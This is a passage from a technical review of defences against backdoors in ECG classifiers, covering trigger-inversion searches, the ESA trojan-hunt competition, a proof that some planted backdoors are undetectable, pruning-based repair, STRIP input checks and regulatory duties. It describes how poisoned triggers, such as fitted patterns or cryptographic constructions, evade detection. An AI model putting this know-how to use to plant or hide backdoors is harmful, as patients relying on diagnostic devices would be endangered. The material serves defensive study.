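Here f_k is the model's output for that finding. This gives one mask size per finding, so a model that reports dozens of findings again has enough sizes for a meaningful median. But some findings occupy more of the recording than others. Replacing one beat can remove the only premature ventricular beat in a recording, while atrial fibrillation runs through all of it. A small mask for premature beats therefore doesn't indicate a backdoor, and a backdoor that hides atrial fibrillation might need a mask of average size and so go undetected.

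The hospital also needs correctly labelled recordings of every finding it wants to test, and these are hardest to get for the rare and dangerous findings. Nobody appears to have tried this version of the search on an ECG model.

### What the search takes for granted

Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are not the target of a backdoor, which is reasonable if the attacker only wants the model to label arrhythmias "normal". They also assume that the trigger is small and works on recordings of every other class. A backdoor that affects only atrial fibrillation would break the last assumption, because no small pattern would make the model label the other arrhythmias "normal" too. To find such a backdoor, the hospital could search for a trigger for each arrhythmia separately.

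A small mask can also appear without a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that the search can find patterns that work almost perfectly for labels nobody poisoned. In one case, the pattern recovered for the label "airplane" resembled an airplane. The equivalent in a beat classifier would be a wide, misshapen spike that the model correctly classifies as ventricular. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a simple patch.

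Qiu and colleagues found that the type of network matters even when the trigger is a small, fixed patch. They trained four large image networks on each of two datasets, once with clean data and once with a backdoor that succeeded more than 99% of the time. The test distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. The difference between the two indices tended to shrink as the networks got deeper.

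The image version uses one mask for all colour channels. If one mask covered all twelve leads of an ECG, a trigger in a single lead would count as a change to every lead. *TimeGuard* reports that dilution by clean channels also makes trigger searches in forecasting models produce a smeared pattern. One defence that reconstructs triggers increased the distance between the forecasts and the attacker's target only from 14.2 to 14.4. Searching each ECG lead separately might help, but would miss a trigger that needs several leads at once.

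### Results on signals

Jiang and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to their poisoned ECG5000 classifiers, then retrained the models to ignore the pattern it recovered, a step called unlearning. The starting rates below are from the network whose results are consistent with the published drops.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Drop, in points | Attack success after | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
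|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch at the start | 56.1% | 56.1 | 0% | +1.5 |
| Fixed patch over peaks or troughs | 55.9% | 55.4 | 0.5% | +2.1 |
| Mains hum | 76.2% | 32.2 | 44.0% | −1.4 |
| Fitted pattern, victim trains the model | 89.0% | 5.2 | 83.8% | −3.7 |
| Fitted pattern, attacker trains the model | 100% | 1.1 | 98.9% | −0.4 |

The method worked best against the weakest attacks. Results on the other 12 datasets were similar, with drops of 25 to 42 points for mains hum and at most 5.4 points for fitted patterns.

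The formula for the mask explains much of this. One mask and one pattern can describe a fixed patch exactly. They can also approximate a faint hum by blending a wave into the whole beat with a mask value of, say, 0.1. But over 140 values such a mask has a size of 14, twice that of a patch covering seven values, so the search, which favors small masks, is less likely to select it. A fitted pattern differs between recordings, so no single pattern can reproduce it.

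These figures measure repair and don't show whether the anomaly index would have warned the hospital. Huang and colleagues did report which label the test picked. They followed Qiu and colleagues' advice to use only datasets with more than three labels, choosing two movement datasets with four labels and one with eight. They trained five types of network on each, so each attack produced 15 backdoored models. They lowered the threshold for the index from 2 to 0.8 because triggers in time series proved very hard to recover. The new threshold is barely above the 0.67 that every two-label model gets.

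| Attack and search | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang's fitted patterns, standard search | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| FreqBack, standard search | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| FreqBack, search guided by frequency | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Even with the lower threshold, the standard search found no target label in most models. For FreqBack, it named the wrong label as often as the right one. A hospital that trusted a wrong label would work on the wrong part of the model. The published results cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how many clean models the search would wrongly flag at a threshold of 0.8.

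The guided search favours patterns at the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. It found the right label in 10 of 15 models, which is a large improvement. However, FreqBack's triggers favour the same frequencies, which gave the search an advantage it would not have against an unknown attack.

The test could also find the label without finding the trigger. After unlearning, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in five of those ten models. Its success rate fell to zero in only one, and that model's accuracy on clean data dropped from 87.5% to 31.8%. A correct warning is still useful because the hospital can reject the model.

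### A test that assumes no trigger shape

Some tests look for a backdoor's effect inside the network instead of a particular kind of trigger pattern. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called CEPA. It allows a different alteration for each sample, so the trigger may be a patch, a faint overlay or a distortion. It assumes only that all triggered samples shift the network's representation in much the same way, because the network has learned to recognise something they share.

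Let r(x) be the representation of sample x in a chosen layer, d(x) the alteration to that sample, and μ a shift common to all samples. For each label k, the program minimises:

average of [−log P(k | x + d(x)) + λ × ‖r(x + d(x)) − r(x) − μ‖²]

The first term pushes every sample towards label k, and the second pulls the shifts in the representation towards a common shift. The alterations start at zero, and the program is designed to keep them small. For a label without a backdoor, they produce ordinary adversarial examples, and there is no reason to expect these to move the representation in the same direction. For the target label, the common shift should be unusually large and the individual shifts should vary little around it.

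Li and colleagues tested CEPA on small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten clean images per class for the search. They compared the labels using Neural Cleanse's median rule, with a threshold of 2. The table gives the anomaly score for the size of the common shift.

| Trigger | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 27.5 | 9.1 |
| Distortion of the whole image | 7.1 | 4.1 |
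| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Faint picture blended in | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 |

CEPA detected all four triggers in the earlier layer, but in the later layer it missed the chessboard, which is the nearest equivalent of mains hum. Li's team therefore suggests checking several layers, measuring both the size and the consistency of the shifts, and raising an alarm if any score reaches 2. That rule would also have flagged the clean model, which scored 2.02 for consistency in the later layer. With more checks per model, the hospital needs a higher threshold, and it needs more than one clean model to set it.

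The test took about 2 hours for 10 labels and 40 hours for 100. In the one experiment on evasion, the attacker trained the model to blur the common shift but did not escape detection.

No published study has tested CEPA on signals. Its main assumption, that a trigger produces a common shift inside the network, could hold for fitted patterns even though they vary from one recording to the next. Jiang and colleagues suspect instead that their patterns mix deeply with the clean signal in the representation, but they infer this only from the failure of pruning. A harmless device signature could also produce a common shift if the model uses it as a shortcut. CEPA still compares labels by the median rule, so a yes/no detector again scores 0.67 whether or not it contains a backdoor.

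### The Trojan horse hunt

The largest public test of trigger inversion on time series used data from a spacecraft. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the European Space Agency held from May to August 2025. Entrants received 45 models that forecast three channels of telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to Earth. The organisers had made the models by retraining one clean model on slightly different data, and 44 of them contained a trigger. The organisers withheld the poisoned data from entrants, as a supplier might.

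Each trigger T was 75 time steps long and affected one to three channels. When it appeared in the input, the model repeated it in the forecast:

forecast for (x + T) ≈ normal forecast for x + T

Entrants had to reconstruct every trigger. They had clean data and the clean model, and they knew how long the triggers were and that the poisoned models would repeat them. The organisers scored each answer by its average error as a share of the trigger's range, where 0 is perfect. The final ranking used 30 of the models.

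| Answer | Average error |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' method, adapted from Neural Cleanse | 0.150 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| Winner | 0.044 |

The adapted Neural Cleanse was only 13% better than a blank answer. Of the 217 teams, half beat the blank answer and about a third beat the organisers' method, many of them by reusing a solution that another entrant had published. But the best reconstructions were very close to the real triggers, and the winner recovered a random, rapidly changing pattern.

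The winning method tried 35 simple starting shapes, such as steps and waves, at several positions in the input and refined the best one. It then used the models' habit of repeating the trigger. If t is the current guess, the next guess is:

new t = forecast for (x + t) − forecast for x

Applying this rule to the real trigger returns the same trigger, so a starting guess that is close enough can converge to it. The winning entry took about 13 hours for all 45 models, or 17 minutes per model.

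An ECG classifier returns only a few scores, which contain no copy of the trigger to help the hospital find it. The hospital also doesn't know how long the trigger is, and Kotowski and colleagues warn that these exhaustive searches scale poorly to unknown lengths and more complex backdoors. The hospital would have a clean model for comparison only if it were checking an update to a model it already trusted, which is the situation the competition simulated.

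Two of the winners' methods should carry over more easily. The top teams discarded channels that showed no clear response, which counters the smearing that *TimeGuard* describes, and the two best teams tested each candidate at many positions. The competition provides little evidence about false alarms, because only one of the 45 models had no trigger. The second-placed team's search never settled on an answer for that model, so the team entered zeros by hand.

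### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better searches can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In cryptography, a test is efficient if it finishes in a realistic time even as the problem grows. The paper gives two main constructions, which differ in what the tester can see.

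One type of backdoor is designed to evade a tester who can only submit recordings and read the model's answers. It relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The attacker adds a component to the finished model that treats part of the input as a signature and reverses the answer if the signature is valid. To find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof that this tester can't detect the backdoor assumes that secure signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. A tester who can inspect the model's weights might notice the extra component.

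The other construction hides the trigger even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret direction. Adding a small pattern to the input along that direction reverses nearly all the features the first layer computes, which reverses the model's answer. The attacker leaves the training data and the rest of the training unaltered, so checking either would reveal nothing. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem about hidden structure in noisy data.

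The trigger in this second construction is small and fixed, which is the kind Neural Cleanse looks for. No efficient search can reliably find it, because the hospital could then use that search to tell tampered models from clean ones, which the proof rules out. The proof does not cover the deep networks that read ECGs, whose layers all change during training, but the paper gives no reason to think they are safer.

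Both constructions require control over the model, because the attacker either attaches a component or chooses the random weights. A hospital that only contributes recordings can do neither. The developer's program sets the weights, so a contributor's backdoor has to be something that ordinary training picks up from examples. The network can learn a ripple that recurs in every poisoned recording, but valid signatures should have no such common feature. The contributor also leaves poisoned recordings in the training data, whereas the attacker with the secret direction leaves the data clean.

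The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether poisoning by a data contributor can be detected. The results for fitted patterns show that current tests can miss even backdoors that use no cryptography. A hospital that suspects a contributor can ask the supplier to search the training data, but if it suspects the supplier, a passed test on the weights can't rule out a backdoor.

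## Repairing a suspect model and guarding it in use

A hospital or manufacturer that suspects a backdoor can act without finding the trigger. It can change the model's weights to try to remove the backdoor, or leave the model unchanged and check each recording that goes into it.

### Fine-tuning on trusted data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of recordings whose labels the developer trusts. It assumes that clean recordings will change the weights that carry the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why this can fail. A typical unit in a network computes:

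h = max(0, w · z + b)

Here z is the output of the previous layer, and w and b are the unit's weights and bias. If a unit responds only to the trigger, its output h is zero on every clean recording. A slight change to w or b then doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't change the unit.

Fine-tuning on clean data has had mixed results for image models. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on clean images that made up 19% of their dataset. A few passes through these images sharply reduced attack success without harming accuracy, but one type of network still gave the target label for almost 20% of images with a square trigger. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor in a pretrained image encoder can survive fine-tuning of the whole network on clean data.

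Huang and colleagues tried a more drastic version on time series. They reset the classifier's last layer and retrained the whole network, much as a hospital does when it adapts an encoder to a new task. They report that their attack largely survived, so replacing the last layer does not guarantee a clean model.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor sits in units that are mostly inactive on clean recordings. The defender runs trusted recordings through the network and deletes units in order of average activity, lowest first, until accuracy drops too far. Fine-tuning then restores some of the lost accuracy. The table shows the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

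| Task | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs (any wrong answer counts) | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Attack success dropped only after the team had deleted 68% to 82% of the units in the layer it pruned. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and has to rely on accuracy on clean data to decide when to stop pruning.

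Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training can make the backdoor use the same units as the normal task, which breaks the assumption behind pruning. Pruning alone then removed the backdoor from their speech model but also destroyed the model's accuracy. Because clean recordings activated the backdoor's units, fine-tuning could change them, and combining pruning with fine-tuning reduced attack success from 78% to zero.

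In an ECG model, units that recognise a rare arrhythmia may also look idle. Suppose 3 of 1,000 trusted recordings show ventricular tachycardia. A unit that responds only to this rhythm has an average activity close to zero, so pruning deletes it early. If the model then misses all three cases, its accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which is within the 4-point drop that Liu and colleagues allowed when they tested pruning alone. A developer who prunes an ECG model needs to check sensitivity for each dangerous arrhythmia, with enough cases of each.

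### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for units that are easily disturbed. Their method changes each unit's weights and bias by a small proportion:

h = max(0, (1 + δ) w · z + (1 + ξ) b)

A program searches for the values of δ and ξ, within a fixed limit, that most increase the loss on clean data. In Wu and Wang's tests, backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones under these changes, and most of the wrong predictions were the attacker's target label, so the changes had activated the backdoor without the trigger. The method therefore assumes that the backdoor is in the units most sensitive to small changes in their weights.

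To decide which units to delete, the program gives each one a value m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It chooses these values to minimise:

α × loss with m + (1 − α) × worst loss with m and the small changes

The first part protects ordinary performance and the second removes sensitive units. The program then deletes every unit whose m is below a threshold. One of the networks has 11 million weights but only 4,810 units, so a small amount of clean data is enough to choose the values of m.

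Wu and Wang compared the methods on six image attacks, with 500 clean images.

| Repair | Average attack success | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Gentle fine-tuning | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Stronger fine-tuning | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

### Pruning on heartbeats

Jiang and colleagues applied both kinds of pruning to their poisoned ECG5000 classifiers. The starting rates are the same as in the trigger-inversion test.

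| Trigger | Attack success before | After fine-pruning | After adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch at the start | 56.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Fixed patch over peaks or troughs | 55.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Mains hum | 76.2% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Fitted pattern, victim trains the model | 89.0% | 82.9% | 80.6% |
| Fitted pattern, attacker trains the model | 100% | 97.1% | 93.2% |

Pruning cut the success rate of mains-hum triggers by 66 to 70 percentage points, but that of fitted patterns by only 3 to 8. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Against mains hum, both methods worked much better than trigger inversion, which left the success rate at 44%.

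Jiang and colleagues infer from this result that fitted patterns mix deeply with the clean signal. The variation between recordings can't fully explain the small drops, because two of the attacks Wu and Wang tested also used a different trigger for each image, yet adversarial neuron pruning reduced their success from 98.5% and 92.9% to 0.9%.

Another possibility is that the fitted patterns work partly as adversarial examples. The network that makes them learns to push a classifier towards the target label, starting with a classifier trained only on clean beats. Some of its patterns might therefore make an untampered model misclassify beats too, and no repair aimed at a backdoor would stop those. Running the same patterns through a clean model would show whether this happens, but Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

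They also removed only 30% of the units in fine-pruning, a far smaller share than Liu and colleagues needed to remove. Heavier pruning might weaken fitted patterns more, but the pruning tests by Wang's team and the later comparison with E2ABL both suggest that a heartbeat classifier would lose much of its accuracy.

### STRIP

If repair is uncertain, the hospital can check each recording as it arrives. In *STRIP* (2019), Gao, Xu and colleagues use the trigger's strength against it. A trigger that works on any input should still work when the input is mixed with something else, while the answer for a clean input should change. The check has four steps:

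1. Make many copies of the incoming input.
2. Mix each copy with a different clean sample.
3. Run all the mixtures through the model.
4. Raise an alarm if the answers vary too little.

The measure of variation is the average entropy of the answers. If p(n, i) is the probability that the model gives label i for mixture n, then for N mixtures:

H = −(1/N) × sum over n and i of p(n, i) × log₂ p(n, i)

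If a yes/no detector gives a mixture a 99% probability of being normal, the entropy H is 0.08. At 70%, it is 0.88. The defender measures H on clean inputs and sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of them cause an alarm. The check needs only the model's probabilities, so it also works with an online service whose weights are secret.

At that 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of Gao and colleagues' five tests and missed 1.85% in the fifth. But *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which proposes a competing method, found that STRIP caught only 63% to 96% of triggered images on three datasets and missed some faint triggers.

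The sources also disagree about triggers that cover the main content, as mains hum and fitted patterns do in an ECG. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), STRIP fails on them because mixing alters the trigger too. But Gao and colleagues detected a semi-transparent cartoon laid over the whole picture without error. Whether STRIP works probably depends on how much the trigger can be distorted and still activate the backdoor.

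STRIP is weak against a backdoor that works only on certain classes. If the trigger hides atrial fibrillation but has no effect on other rhythms, mixing in another patient's heartbeat may stop the trigger from working, and the model's predictions will then vary as they do for a clean recording.

### Why two ECGs do not mix like two images

Blending two ECGs produces a single trace with a new rhythm, whereas a viewer can often still recognise both images in a blend of two photographs. If one patient's heart beats 60 times a minute and another's 75 times, the mixture has about 22 unevenly spaced spikes in ten seconds and could look like atrial fibrillation. A model might classify every mixture of a clean normal recording as atrial fibrillation, and STRIP would treat that constant answer as a sign of a backdoor.

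Single beats lined up at their spikes are easier to mix, because the average of two beats still looks like a beat. But if nearly all the clean samples are normal, a normal beat will stay "normal" in most mixtures and cause false alarms. A hospital worried about hidden arrhythmias could run the check only on recordings the model calls normal, and mix them only with arrhythmias. If the model still calls every mixture normal, the recording is worth reviewing.

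Another problem for yes/no detectors is that H averages the uncertainty of the separate answers and does not measure whether they agree. If the model calls half the mixtures normal and half abnormal, each with 99% probability, H is 0.08, the same as if it had called them all normal with that probability. Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy would give 1, the highest possible value.

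The strength of the two signals matters too. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, point out that simply adding two sound recordings ignores how loud each one is. They scale the second recording p before adding it to x:

mixture = x + α × p, where α = √(sum of x² / (10^(q/10) × sum of p²))

Here q is the chosen ratio of the two signals' strengths in decibels, and at q = 0 they are equally strong. Without this step, a strong ECG could mask a weak one and its trigger.

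There is also no settled way to mix data that unfold over time. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests two versions of STRIP, one of which averages each input over time before mixing and so discards all timing. Mixing patients' median beats would similarly remove the irregular spacing between beats that reveals atrial fibrillation on an ECG.

The test of STRIP closest to an ECG used one-second spoken commands. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, set the threshold so that 3% of clean inputs caused a false alarm. On average, 3.55% of the triggered sound recordings still got through, compared with none of the triggered images. These triggers were the same in every recording. A trigger fitted to one patient's heartbeat might stop working when STRIP adds another heartbeat, and STRIP would then let the original recording pass.

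### A second reading after filtering

A simpler check is to run the model on each recording twice, once as usual and once after extra filtering or resampling. If the output changes from "normal" to "ventricular tachycardia", a cardiologist should look at the trace. Any extra filter has to be stronger than the ones already in use, which may have removed some triggers by accident.

Comparing the model's answers before and after processing a recording works only if the processing removes the trigger and leaves the arrhythmia. A 40 Hz low-pass filter should expose a backdoor that depends on mains hum. A smooth trigger in the same frequency range as the heartbeat would pass through the filter, and the model would answer "normal" both times, so matching answers don't show that a recording is free of triggers. A model may also change its answer because it never saw signals filtered this heavily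 in training, so the hospital should first count how often the answers disagree on trusted recordings.

Xin and Lv use a more selective filter for speech. Their network suppresses selected small blocks of time and frequency in a recording before it goes through the model again. They assume that the trigger mostly lies outside the frequencies of speech, as an ultrasonic pulse does. This assumption suits ECGs poorly, because the usual filters have already removed most frequencies outside the heartbeat's range. Training the network also requires clean versions of the poisoned recordings, which a hospital under attack would not normally have.

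### Comparison with an independent detector

A second detector can catch a hidden arrhythmia even when the trigger is unknown. It might be a model trained on other hospitals' data or a program with fixed rules, such as one that measures how irregular the RR intervals are. A fixed-rule program uses no training data, so poisoned recordings can't give it a backdoor. Two trained models are independent only if they share no training recordings and no pretrained encoder. Even then, they can make the same mistakes if both were trained on recordings from similar ECG machines.

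The cost is false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recordings show atrial fibrillation. The main model has a sensitivity of 90% and correctly clears 98% of the other recordings. The second detector also has a sensitivity of 90% but clears only 95% of the others. The hospital reviews a recording when the main model finds no atrial fibrillation and the second detector does. If the two make their errors independently and no trigger is present, the numbers are:

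| | With atrial fibrillation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 50 | 950 |
| Main model finds nothing | 5 | 931 |
| Second detector disagrees | 4.5 | 46.6 |

The hospital would review about 51 recordings per 1,000, of which 47 would be false alarms. If noisy traces cause errors in both detectors, the detectors would disagree less often. At the extreme, if the second detector also wrongly flags all 19 recordings that the main model wrongly flags, 28 or 29 false alarms would remain.

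If one in 1,000 recordings with atrial fibrillation carries a trigger, or one in 20,000 recordings overall, the hospital would have to review about 930 false alarms for each triggered recording. The second detector would also miss a tenth of the triggered recordings. The check would be inefficient as a defence against backdoors alone, but in every 20,000 recordings it would also find about 90 cases that the main model missed through ordinary error. At ten seconds per reading, the 51 reviews per 1,000 recordings would take less than nine minutes.

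In continuous monitoring, the same detectors would produce over 400 false alarms a day for a patient without atrial fibrillation, because a day contains 8,640 ten-second windows. The hospital would have to require several disagreements in a row before raising an alarm, or make the second detector less sensitive.

The hospital can learn little about the cause from one disagreement. If many disagreements come from one device or share the same ripple, the hospital has reason to suspect a trigger or a shortcut and to send the recordings to the manufacturer.

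### What manufacturers must show regulators

Repair is mainly the manufacturer's job. Hospitals often lack access to the model's weights, and under the EU's AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties. US and EU regulators both treat data poisoning as a security risk, but they ask for different evidence.

| Text | Legal force | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
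| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Recommendations | Origin, collection and labelling of data; separate test data; performance by patient group; security controls and tests |
| FDA guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, June 2025 version | Recommendations, alongside legal duties for connected devices | Threat model; risk assessment; security design; test reports; list of software components; plan for handling vulnerabilities |
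| Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Binding once it applies | Measures against poisoning, described in the technical documentation with the origin, labelling and cleaning of the data |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists data poisoning among several threats to AI-enabled devices in its draft guidance on them. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance covers medical devices in general. Its recommendations are not binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected devices to submit a list of software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities.

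Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that tamper with training data or pretrained components, which would include a pretrained ECG encoder. An arrhythmia detector counts as high-risk if EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess it. The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Manufacturers need to check whether a later date applies, and whether the FDA has replaced either of its documents.

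None of the three texts prescribes a particular backdoor test or sets a tolerable poisoning rate. A manufacturer could strengthen its case by planting a known backdoor in a test copy of its model, then showing that its repair removes the backdoor and preserves sensitivity for each arrhythmia. Evidence about the data is harder to supply when the model is built on someone else's encoder, because the list of software components may name the encoder but does not normally identify the recordings used to train it.
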